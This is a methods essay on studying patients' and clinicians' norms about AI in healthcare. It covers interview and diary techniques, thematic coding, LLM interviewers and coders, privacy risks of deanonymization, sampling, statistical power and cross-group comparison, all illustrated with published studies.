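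Many patients have never knowingly received an AI-drafted message, so the interviewer needs a case to show them. It could be a printed reply about a blood test, which the patient reads and comments on before learning that AI drafted it. Her first reaction will probably be a feeling, such as "I don't like that". Probes can establish whether she also thinks that the doctor broke a rule:

- "Did the doctor do anything wrong, or was it just not for you?" If it just wasn't for her, she has stated a preference.
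- "Would it be all right if another patient got this and was happy with it?" If so, she is probably not proposing a rule for all doctors.
- "What would other patients here say the doctor should have done?" Her answer is a normative expectation.
- "How many of the doctors here do you think mention it?" Her answer is an empirical expectation.

The interviewer can also look for a conditional preference by asking a doctor about a time they did something their colleagues didn't.

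Interviewees are often polite, so a patient who thinks the interviewer works for the hospital or helped build the software may praise it and complain only to her family. Guven and colleagues told their interviewers to ask one question at a time, avoid leading questions, withhold judgement and accept a refusal to answer. It also helps if interviewers say early on that they had no part in building the software, and ask the patient what she would change about it.

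With the patient's consent, the interviewer records the conversation and has it transcribed. The transcript should include the interviewer's questions, because a patient's mention of privacy is much weaker evidence that it worried her if the interviewer raised it first.

### Coding a passage and building themes

Thematic analysis is a method of labelling passages of text and grouping the labels, called codes, into themes. Suppose that the patient with the blood test gives this invented answer:

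> "I didn't mind, honestly. It was clearer than what he usually writes. But you're supposed to say, aren't you? My sister would be furious. If it had been about the lump, I'd want him to have written it himself. I suppose they all use it now."

| Words | Code | What they are evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I didn't mind" | Comfortable with an undisclosed draft | Her attitude |
| "clearer than what he usually writes" | Draft improves clarity | A reason for the attitude |
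| "you're supposed to say" | Doctors should disclose | A rule, though it may be her own view, other people's or her idea of the law |
| "My sister would be furious" | Expects a relative to disapprove | A belief about one other person, too little for a normative expectation |
| "If it had been about the lump" | Doctor should write serious news | A limit on what she accepts |
| "they all use it now" | Believes AI use is common | An empirical expectation about using AI, but not about disclosing it |

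A hurried coder might label the whole answer "positive about AI" or "wants transparency" and lose most of it. "Aren't you?" invites agreement, and the interviewer would have done better to ask who says so.

The researcher then compares codes across interviews. If other patients also accept drafted reminders but not drafted bad news, a theme might be "the more serious the news, the more the doctor should write". "Trust" would be a poor theme, since it only names a topic.

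Several people usually share the analysis. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a diary study of patients, three authors separately coded the material from seven participants and met weekly to discuss disagreements. Two authors used the resulting list of codes to code the rest, and three authors then grouped the codes into four themes.

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading. Two coders who scored students' answers for Guven and colleagues gave the same score for relevance 93% of the time, but nearly every score was a 5, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.37. When scoring how specific the answers were, the coders matched exactly on 53%, yet alpha was 0.65, slightly below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally want for even tentative conclusions.

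Some researchers reject such measures. In reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's own perspective is part of the method. Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, explain that there is no single right result and that different teams may arrive at different themes. That is reasonable for a study of what illness means to people, but a hospital that plans to base a rule on interviews has a greater need to know whether a second team would have drawn the same rule from them.

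Researchers who count codes can easily mistake the number of participants who mention a concern for the number who share it. If nine of twenty patients bring up privacy, the other eleven may also care about it, but they may not have thought of it or the conversation may have gone elsewhere. A researcher who wants a count should ask everyone the question, preferably in a survey.

### Choosing between interviews, groups and diaries

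Individual interviews suit private matters and complicated personal rules, and researchers have used them with Reddit moderators and with people who turn to LLMs for mental health support. In a group, participants have to give each other reasons, and a norm can become visible when one person's remark shocks the rest. But participants may also express agreement they don't feel. Diaries are best for studying habits and opinions that change with use, provided people keep writing. For the practice with the AI-drafted replies, it would be sensible to interview doctors individually, since few would admit in front of colleagues that they skim the drafts, and to bring patients together to argue about when a notice is necessary.

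### STELA: four communities discuss a chatbot's answers

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, used group discussion to write rules for chatbots. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, wanted to hear from people whom developers seldom consult. They recruited 44 Americans in four groups: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The work had four stages:

1. Experts on hateful speech listed harmful themes for each group. The researchers then prompted a language model to play both a hostile user and a chatbot, and selected six to ten of the resulting dialogues per session. They wanted borderline cases, since nobody needs to discuss an obvious insult.
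2. Participants rated each dialogue on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and wrote down their reasons. They then met by video for 90 minutes, in eight sessions, with a professional moderator. After discussing a dialogue they rated it again, without seeing each other's ratings.
3. Two authors separately turned comments into rules. A complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. After merging similar rules, they had 38.
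4. Four outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot replied that five years in industry meant the user was no longer underprivileged. A participant objected that this could put someone off higher education altogether. One comment from the Southeast Asian groups was that the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge the case and referred the user to a source that could.

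All four groups wanted the chatbot to give accurate information with sources and to avoid assumptions about the user, stereotypes and personal opinions. Only Latina/o/x participants asked it to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and only African American participants asked it not to infer race from skin colour.

Bergman and colleagues compared the result with rules that developers had published by 2023 for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each ruleset in some of the ten categories they used. A rule could count in more than one category.

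| The chatbot should be | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble about what it knows | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Honest about itself | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |

These percentages also don't measure how many participants supported each kind of rule. A rule went into the set even if only one of the two authors had spotted it, so a single participant's remark could count as much as a demand from all eight sessions. The choice of dialogues also affected the results. Participants spent 90 minutes on answers about race, gender and culture, so they naturally talked about bias and had little occasion to mention privacy or human rights, which do not appear in their rules. The comparison still shows that developers had written almost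 nothing about impartiality, which these participants cared about a great deal.

A confident speaker can dominate a group, so that the transcript mostly records one person's view. The moderator made sure people took turns, and private ratings let quieter members disagree, but the rules came from what people said aloud. A participant who agrees in the discussion but leaves their rating unchanged has probably not been persuaded.

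Bergman and colleagues call their method norm elicitation and cite Bicchieri, but participants rated what they themselves found appropriate, so the ratings measure attitudes.

### What four weeks of diaries add

Cao and colleagues followed 25 patients in China who used LLMs while seeking medical care. Each day for four weeks, the patients reported what they had asked an LLM, what role it had played, whether they trusted it and how they felt. If they had also seen a clinician, they described the visit and how they dealt with conflicting advice. Of the 587 entries, 478 were about LLMs alone, 29 about clinicians alone and 80 about both. The researchers asked the patients about particular entries in closing interviews of 30 to 90 minutes.

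The diaries recorded patients' reactions over time, whereas a single interview would have covered only one day. One woman with kidney stones, who had rarely used an LLM before, wrote in her 25th entry that she had first thought of it as a machine reciting rules but now felt she was talking to an old friend. Another patient, unwell and already impatient, found the answers rambling and felt worse after reading them. A third complained on her third day that the advice often contradicted the previous day's, a detail she might have forgotten a month later.

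The diaries also recorded how patients divided the work between doctor and LLM. After a doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy, one patient consulted an LLM, decided to have a single round that month, and confirmed with the doctor at a later visit that this was viable. Patients generally came to expect a diagnosis and a plan from the doctor, and everyday instructions from the LLM. Expectations like these could become norms about roles, but the diary questions covered trust and satisfaction, not what doctors or patients ought to do. A weekly question such as "Did anyone do something this week that they shouldn't have?" would have come closer to eliciting norms.

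The study's design may have influenced some of the findings. The researchers told patients repeatedly that LLMs supplement professional care and do not replace it, and patients then described the two as complementary. They paid patients $1.50 for each entry but nothing for a day without a consultation, which gave patients a small reason to consult. More than half of the entries mentioned emotional support, but the form had asked about positive emotions. The sample was also narrow. Of the 25 patients, 21 were women and 23 had a bachelor's degree, and the average age was 25. Seven others had dropped out, and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too brief or off topic. Those ten may have included people for whom the LLM didn't matter much.

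Translation can also change a finding. The patients wrote in Mandarin, and the researchers translated the quotations. One patient compared the LLM to a *haiwang*, which the paper translates as "player" and explains in a footnote as someone who keeps several casual romances at once. Without the footnote, an English reader could miss the accusation of insincerity. Words like "should", "appropriate" and "polite" are riskier because they look easy to translate. Researchers should code in the original language where they can, and have a second bilingual person check any passages a conclusion depends on.

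### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used an LLM as the interviewer. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, is meant to produce guidance for training models. They tried it on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes.

Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so the researchers gave GPT-4 four follow-up questions to get past it. It could ask what the person pays attention to in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by the value themselves, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. Human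 interviewers could use the same questions.

GPT-4 condensed each participant's answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person attends to when choosing, limited to things that matter for their own sake. For someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, the card would include whether the place is intimate enough for a real conversation, but not whether it is open. Participants could edit the card, and 97% arrived at a version that satisfied them.

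The model next wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one for that type of situation. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D also gains support from the judgement that A is wiser than B. In the abortion case, this ranking moved a value called "Informed Autonomy" towards the top. Women who had considered an abortion articulated this value more often than any other, and nobody had designated them as experts.

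Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. These figures are impressive for such a divisive subject, but GPT-4 had written both the cards and the stories, and it writes persuasively. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by having the model write an equally good story in the opposite direction and checking whether participants approve of that too.

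The method has a further drawback for research on norms, because it uses the rules people state only to find the values behind them. A patient who says "doctors must tell us" might leave with a card about honesty or respect. A hospital would learn why she wants disclosure, but would still need to find out whether she expects it for an appointment reminder.

### AI interviewers

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to talk to an interviewer built from the same model. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same questions and adapted the follow-ups to their answers. Some people first asked for help with email, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they often said they wanted more time with their families.

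The 18.8% who hoped for "professional excellence" and the 26.7% who worried about unreliability can't be compared directly. Claude assigned each person's main hope to one category, so someone who wanted both a better job and better health counted once, but it could assign several worries to the same person. The participants were also volunteers who already used Claude, and Claude interviewed them about products like itself. People may be polite to a chatbot they are fond of, and one South Korean user, regretting a lost friendship, told the interviewer "I talked more with you".

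Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers directly. They randomly assigned students to one or the other, used the same guide and text-chat window for both, and told the students which they had. They analysed 41 interviews:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median length | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 14 | 31 |
| Average text from the student | 1,968 characters | 3,244 characters |
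| Average length of an answer | 150 characters | 112 characters |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Students who skipped a question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but with so few students, human interviewers could still have a real advantage of half a point in specificity. The researchers can't tell why students skipped questions only with the AI. The students may have tired of its follow-up questions, or found it easier to refuse a machine. If refusing is easier, that could help research on norms, where a skipped question does less damage than a polite but false answer.

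The comparison tested neither human nor AI interviewers at their best. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and because they typed, they had no tone of voice to work with and few chances to build rapport. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, far weaker than current commercial systems. On the first day it repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns of shallow follow-ups, misunderstood answers and trouble when people switch language, and recommends AI interviewers as a complement, for short interviews that people complete on their own.

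### LLMs as coders, and the risk to privacy

Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, tested whether LLMs can do the coding. They used the transcript of a two-hour discussion among seven people with long-term conditions about a proposed AI health tool. A panel of researchers decided which of ten codes applied to each of 124 passages. Two other researchers and three LLM-based systems then coded the same transcript without seeing the panel's decisions. The two researchers agreed with the panel on 92.7% of decisions, and the LLMs on 93.5%.

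These figures sound better than they are. On average the panel applied a code to only 7.8% of passages, so a coder who never applied any code would have scored 92.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the coder who applies no codes, both equal 0.922 and κ is 0. The humans and the LLMs both averaged a κ of 0.34. The humans found 34% of the codes that the panel had applied, and the LLMs found 30%. Hill and colleagues rightly conclude that the LLMs were no worse than the human analysts at this task. However, neither group came close to reproducing the panel's coding.

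When the coders had to devise their own codes, only ChatGPT-5 met the researchers' standard for being no worse than the humans. About 1% of the quotations the LLMs cited did not support the code. The error rate was 12.4% when the researchers also counted partial matches and facilitators' words that the LLMs had coded as participants'. In a study of norms, misattributing speech this way could make an interviewer's suggestion look like a norm the patient holds. The LLMs also tended to describe a lack of personal care as a fault in the system, while the human analysts described it as something that happened between people. Hill and colleagues recommend LLMs for sorting large amounts of text into fixed categories, with a person checking every quotation, and human analysts for deeper interpretation.

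Vikan and colleagues had less success using a small model on an interview with a Norwegian operating-room nurse. The model offered little help and saved no time, and its answers became more credible only after the researchers translated the interview into English. A current model would surely handle Norwegian better. The researchers chose a model that runs offline because patient-safety interviews are confidential, and they asked the original participants for new consent before using it.

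Sending transcripts to a commercial LLM gives another company access to them, and removing names may not be enough to protect the speakers. Anthropic tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals and published the transcripts without names. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that an LLM with web search could identify some of the scientists among them. *AgentDoxx* (2026) checked all 1,250 transcripts and matched 61 to a named individual, but had no list of true identities to confirm the matches. A patient who describes a rare illness, her job and her town could be just as easy to find. Running the model locally keeps her transcript away from an outside provider, but does not protect her once someone publishes it. Guven and colleagues released their scores and analysis code but withheld the transcripts and the students' individual characteristics, because in a group of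 41, age, gender, region of origin and course together come close to identifying one person.

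## Choosing participants and comparing groups

Most of the patients in Cao and colleagues' diary study were young women with degrees, and everyone who spoke to Anthropic's interviewer already had a Claude account. A hospital can't learn from either study what an older man who has never used a chatbot would accept. A researcher who wants to inform rules for a whole hospital or forum has to decide whose views to collect and where to find those people. If patients and doctors then seem to disagree, the researcher also has to rule out other explanations, such as a difference in age or in the wording of the questions.

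### People affected by systems they never use

Potential participants include all of a system's stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses it, is responsible for it or is affected by it. For AI-drafted replies at the practice, these are the doctors who send them and the patients who receive them, but also the manager who bought the software, the receptionist who takes the complaints, and the daughter who reads messages aloud to a patient with poor eyesight. If the practice also has an ambient scribe, they include the brother whose drinking a patient mentions during a consultation, since he isn't in the room and cannot agree to the recording. On a forum, machine-written advice also affects members who read without posting.

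Many patients don't know whether AI is used in their care. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 16% of American adults said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports another Pew finding, that 53% felt they had little or no control over such use. A researcher who recruits only people who have knowingly encountered medical AI will miss most patients, including those with the strongest case for being notified.

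*Perspectives and Experiences With Large Language Models in Health Care* (Sumner et al., 2025) surveyed healthcare staff, students and academics in Singapore and excluded 95 respondents who had never heard of LLMs. Excluding them makes sense for questions about experience with the technology, but for questions about norms it would be better to include them and describe the system in plain words, since they too can receive a letter that an LLM wrote.

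Some stakeholders cannot fill in a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, surveyed 240 doctors and nurses and 480 patients or caregivers in five large Chinese hospitals. They excluded people who had a cognitive impairment or could not communicate in Mandarin. Caregivers might be able to speak for some of those people. The 120 caregivers surveyed were about as willing to use LLMs as the 360 patients (38% and 39%), but they answered for themselves, so we don't know how well they would represent a relative with dementia.

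### Where participants come from

| Source | How researchers recruit | Whom they tend to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability panel | They select people at random from the population and invite them | People who refuse, have no fixed address or don't speak the survey's languages |
| Crowdsourcing site | They pay people who have signed up for online tasks | People who are rarely online or too ill to take on tasks, and most clinicians |
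| Clinic | They approach patients in waiting rooms and wards | People who cannot get an appointment, cannot afford one or avoid doctors |
| Social media | They post a link | Non-members, people who have left, and members who rarely respond to anything |
| Purposive selection | They pick people who have particular characteristics | Anyone whose relevance they did not foresee |

Pew uses a panel of randomly selected American adults (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). Pollsters calculate margins of error by assuming random selection, but they also publish them for other kinds of sample. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) gives a margin of ±3.3 points for 1,000 people from a panel that the firm recruits in several ways. That margin accounts for chance variation in who is selected, but not for the possibility that people who join panels are more comfortable with technology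 than people who don't.

A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who takes part. Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Perception of Generative AI in Healthcare*, surveyed about 3,100 American adults in 2023 and a similar number in 2025 through Outbreaks Near Me, a disease-tracking platform that relies on public participation. If its participants are unusually interested in health technology, surveying ten times as many of them would only measure their views more precisely.

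Many studies of AI rely on crowdsourcing because it is quick and cheap. Yun and Bickmore (2025) recruited 297 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to ask how they looked for health information online. Only 63 had used a chatbot for it, and 30 of those (48%) said they had followed its advice. With so few users, the margin of error on that percentage is about 12 points either way, and this doesn't account for how people who do paid tasks on a computer differ from everyone else.

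In a clinic, by contrast, researchers can reach people who are ill, and few refuse. For *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, Buhr, Blaikie and colleagues (2026) recruited 123 patients at a German university hospital, and only 19 declined. Hospitals are also a practical place to recruit where researchers have no national panel. For *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues (2026) obtained 500 completed questionnaires from patients recruited at hospitals in three Jordanian governorates.

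But recruiting in a waiting room reaches only people who have managed to see a doctor. The patients Buhr and colleagues surveyed rated their confidence in doctors' recommendations at a median of 5 out of 6, and in recommendations from LLMs alone at a median of 2. The people in KFF's poll who asked AI about their health and never followed up with a clinician might have answered differently. Some patients may also hesitate to criticise doctors on a form that the doctors' own department hands out.

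Posting a link on a bereavement forum is the natural way to recruit for a study of the forum's norms, because those norms belong to its members. But people with strong feelings about AI are the most likely to click, and anyone who left because machine-written condolences disgusted them will never see the link. The researcher also can't calculate a response rate without knowing how many members saw it.

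Purposive selection is best for interviews. Yang and colleagues chose 15 professionals and 15 patients or caregivers who differed in background and skill with digital tools. Choosing varied participants helps bring out a wide range of concerns.

Researchers can also combine random selection with deliberate choice. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of its members, so percentages for that group will have a margin of error of about 10 points. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, dealt with this by recruiting extra people from minority groups for an experiment with 2,675 respondents. The extra respondents then have to be given less weight when describing the whole population, or the minority will count for too much.

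### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that 60% of doctors and 50% of patients would accept an AI draft that nobody mentions. A survey of a few people from each group could easily miss this difference, or show it the wrong way round. The probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. By convention, they call a difference significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the groups are in fact the same. The number of people needed in each group is then

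n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The gap between the groups is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap half as large requires about four times as many people. To detect a difference between 55% and 50%, a researcher would need roughly 1,560 people in each group.

Many studies have far fewer. With 37 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is

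1.96 × √(0.25/37 + 0.25/37) ≈ 0.23

or 23 points. If such a study found the ten-point gap exactly, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 33 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Its power is only about 14%, so it would miss the gap about six times in seven. When it did find a significant difference, that difference would have to be about 23 points, more than twice the real one. Small studies that report a striking contrast between groups are therefore likely to exaggerate it.

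### Whether both groups answered the same question

Large numbers don't help if doctors and patients understand a question differently. Measurement equivalence means that people with the same view give the same answer, on average, whichever group they belong to. Statisticians often write a person's answer to an item as

x = τ + λη + ε

where η is the person's actual view, with zero as the average, λ is how strongly the answer depends on that view, τ is the typical answer of someone with an average view, and ε is random error. Suppose that doctors and patients trust AI equally. Doctors, however, take "AI" in the item to mean their scheduling software, while patients think of a machine that diagnoses them. If τ is 3.4 for the doctors and 3.0 for the patients, the survey will show a gap of 0.4 in trust that does not exist.

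With several items on the same topic, researchers can test for this. They fit the model to both groups, first letting λ and τ differ between the groups, then requiring the same λ, and finally requiring the same τ as well. If the last step makes the fit clearly worse, they shouldn't compare the groups' averages. An easier precaution is to have a few people from each group think aloud in the pilot.

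Yang and colleagues developed separate questionnaires for professionals and for patients. They report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.85, which means that responses to the items within each scale were closely related. But alpha can be high in both groups even if they interpret the items differently. In comparisons between countries, such as Veisi and colleagues' study of Iran, Germany and the US, translation may also change a question's meaning.

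American polls give an idea of how much wording matters:

- Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, report that about a quarter of adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI.
- A January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults by the survey firm SSRS found 42% open to AI as part of their care.
- Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes a Gallup survey in which over half were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician could review and override them.
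- Pew's figure of 60% uncomfortable came from a question about a provider who relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment.

These polls could be used to claim that most Americans accept AI in medicine or that most reject it. The answer options matter too, since nearly a third of Handler and colleagues' respondents chose the neutral one. The polls also disagree about the trend, since SSRS found openness down from 52% in 2024, while Vaidya reports that Gallup found patients growing more comfortable. Comparing patients from one of these polls with doctors from another would mostly reflect differences in the questions.

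### Age, experience and chance findings

Two groups may answer the same questions differently for reasons unrelated to their roles. Suppose 60% of people under 50 and 40% of older people accept an undisclosed draft, whether they are doctors or patients. If 70% of the doctors but only 30% of the patients are under 50, then 54% of doctors and 46% of patients will accept it. The gap disappears when the researcher compares people in the same age group or includes age in a regression.

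Experience with AI may matter more than age. In Handler and colleagues' survey, 36.6% of those who had already used AI for healthcare had a lot or a great deal of trust in it to interpret laboratory or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of the rest. People with more education were also more favourable, with 46.3% of college graduates wanting physicians to use AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. But college graduates were about twice as likely as high school graduates to have used AI for healthcare, so experience may explain some of the difference between education groups. Handler and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether using AI makes people more favourable towards it or whether people who already favour it are more likely to use it.

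Adjusting for experience with AI can also go too far. Doctors may know more about AI because of their job, so a regression that holds experience constant compares doctors and patients who are more alike than the real ones. This comparison helps explain why the two groups disagree, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will object should also look at the unadjusted figures.

The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more differences will appear by chance. If the groups are identical, 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of producing at least one false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. After allowing for multiple comparisons, Handler and colleagues found no significant differences by political affiliation, insurance or overall health. Such differences may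 still exist, but they are unlikely to be as large as the differences by experience.

Sumner and colleagues compared answers to 12 questions by seven characteristics, including sex, age, education and job category. That makes roughly 80 tests, each at the 5% threshold, so chance alone would produce about four significant results. They found 18. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 80, which gives about 0.0006, and judging by the confidence intervals, only five of the 18 would pass. Three show that people who had never used an LLM were less confident about using one, less likely to recommend one and less likely to think that LLMs met an unmet need. The other two concern age. The results for sex, ethnic group, residency and education fail this stricter test. Some may still be real, because the correction is cautious, but they need a second study.

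### Patients and clinicians

Yang and colleagues found that 116 of 240 professionals (48%) and 187 of 480 patients or caregivers (39%) were willing to adopt LLMs for medical information and decision support. The groups probably do differ, but the gap of 9.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 17, so it could be trivial or fairly large. The professionals were ten years younger on average (40 versus 50). Because the researchers analysed each group in a separate regression, they did not adjust the gap for age or education.

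Professionals rated LLMs as more useful than patients did (2.98 against 2.61 on a five-point scale) and worried more about privacy (3.23 against 2.72). Yang and colleagues describe trust as comparable (3.09 against 2.83, p = 0.20), but this must be a mistake, because the confidence intervals they give for the two averages do not overlap, and recalculating from their figures gives a p-value below 0.01.

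The study has other errors. The averages for trust in one pair of tables match those for usefulness in another, so the labels were probably swapped. The number of patients who had used an LLM before is 125 in one table and 211 in another. These errors make it hard to rely on the study's main conclusion, that trust predicts willingness better than anything else. Among patients, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of being willing by 36, which would raise a 10% chance of being willing to 80%. An effect that large suggests that the questions about trust and willingness measured almost the same thing.

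The interviews are more informative than the gap in willingness about how the two groups differ. Professionals talked about accountability and about fitting LLMs into their work, while patients and caregivers wanted reassurance, fair access and answers they could understand. A hospital could satisfy one group without doing anything for the other.

Gallup's survey also included clinicians. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the figure for patients. The 36% measures clinicians' beliefs about their patients, which few surveys of medical AI collect. The headline of Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) is about doctors' own comfort, which that figure does not measure.

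The 20-point gap is still misleading, because it is the difference between a share of patients and a share of clinicians. Even if every clinician had known that 56% of patients were comfortable, they could all reasonably have answered that their patients were, and the gap would have been 44 points in the other direction. Clinicians also see more old and sick people than a national poll includes, so some sceptical clinicians may be right about their own patients. A better method would be to ask each clinician how many of their last ten patients would be comfortable, then ask those same patients.

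Clinicians and patients sometimes hardly differ. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians and 68% of patients worry that relying on AI will erode clinical skills. The company sells software and reference works to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Detecting a six-point difference at these levels with 80% power would take about 890 people per group.

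### Job role, age, illness and country

Job category was not a significant predictor in Sumner and colleagues' survey, but the researchers grouped doctors, nurses, pharmacists, dentists and students together and compared them with administrators, researchers and other support staff, so any disagreement between doctors and nurses would not show up. Role may also have an indirect effect through LLM use, because about 30% of the care providers and students had never used an LLM, compared with 19% of the support staff, and the regression treated use as a separate characteristic. The survey ran from July to October 2023, when LLMs were much weaker, and recruited mainly through a health system's email lists. In Yang and colleagues' study, 47% of doctors and 51% of nurses were willing to use LLMs, but with 159 doctors and 81 nurses, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points.

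Age is clearly related to who uses chatbots, as Pew's figures show, but less so to what people think of them. Yang and colleagues found that willing and unwilling people were almost the same age on average, among both professionals and patients. In Yun and Bickmore's sample, age had a weak correlation (−0.16) with using chatbots for health.

One of the stronger age differences in Singapore was in whether staff reported a social expectation to use LLMs. The odds of reporting no such expectation fell by 4% with each year of age, so they were less than half as high for someone 20 years older (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). Older staff seem to have felt more pressure to use LLMs. This is one of the few questions in these surveys that comes close to measuring a normative expectation.

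There is little evidence on how illness affects people's views. Buhr and colleagues compared 20 patients who had cancer with 103 who did not and found no significant difference in their views of LLMs and doctors. With groups of that size, a difference between two percentages would have a margin of error of about 24 points, and the researchers call the comparison underpowered. Robertson and colleagues avoided the need for sick participants by randomly assigning people to vignettes about leukaemia or sleep apnoea. This isolates the effect of the disease in the vignette, but imagining leukaemia is very different from having it, so the results may not apply to patients.

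Comparing countries across separate studies is risky. In Yang and colleagues' main table, 26% of Chinese patients and caregivers had used an LLM, compared with 59% of Buhr and colleagues' German patients. But the Chinese survey ended in March 2025 and the German one began that August, at a time when LLM use was growing rapidly, and the hospitals treated different kinds of patient. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) ran one survey in many countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, which is a better approach. Even then, people who reach a hospital in a country with few hospitals are a more select group than hospital patients in Germany.

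National averages can also hide large regional differences. Among the professionals Yang and colleagues studied, 24% of those in the poorest provinces were willing to use LLMs, compared with 70% in one of the two richer groups of provinces (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which). This 46-point difference is about five times the gap between professionals and patients.

### Willingness to use and approval

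Yang and colleagues mainly asked whether people would use an LLM. Many studies of patients measure something similar. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a 2026 systematic review, covers, for example, a study of 100 patients' intention to use AI at a heart centre in Singapore and another of 212 patients' acceptance of AI for diagnosing prostate cancer from scans. Such results help a hospital predict demand, but they don't show what people consider right. For example, a doctor might use AI drafts to keep up with work and still think that patients deserve a notice, while a patient who never wants a chatbot's advice herself might see nothing wrong with her neighbour taking it.

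Of the 845 people Sumner and colleagues surveyed, 749 agreed that LLMs should be used in healthcare, but 221 had never used an LLM for any purpose. Therefore, at least 125 people supported using LLMs in healthcare without ever having used one.

Doctors can also approve of using AI themselves but object to patients using it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 American physicians used AI professionally, but nearly half said they would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Patients don't seem to share this objection, since understanding lab results was a common reason for using chatbots in Pew's survey. A survey that measured only willingness to use AI would have shown that both groups were keen, but missed their disagreement about how patients should use it.

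Questions about specific tasks get closer to what people think is acceptable. In Verasight's poll, 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. A hospital could more easily base a rule on that figure than on one for general openness to AI. But the poll doesn't show whether those respondents think patients who feel differently should be free to choose.

### Disagreement within groups

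In Yang and colleagues' data, a professional and a patient or caregiver were about as likely to disagree as two people from the same group. The professionals were split almost in half, with 116 willing and 124 unwilling or uncertain. If we pick two professionals at random, the chance that one is willing and the other is not is 2 × 0.48 × 0.52, or about 50%. The chance is about 48% for two patients or caregivers, and about 50% for one professional and one patient or caregiver.

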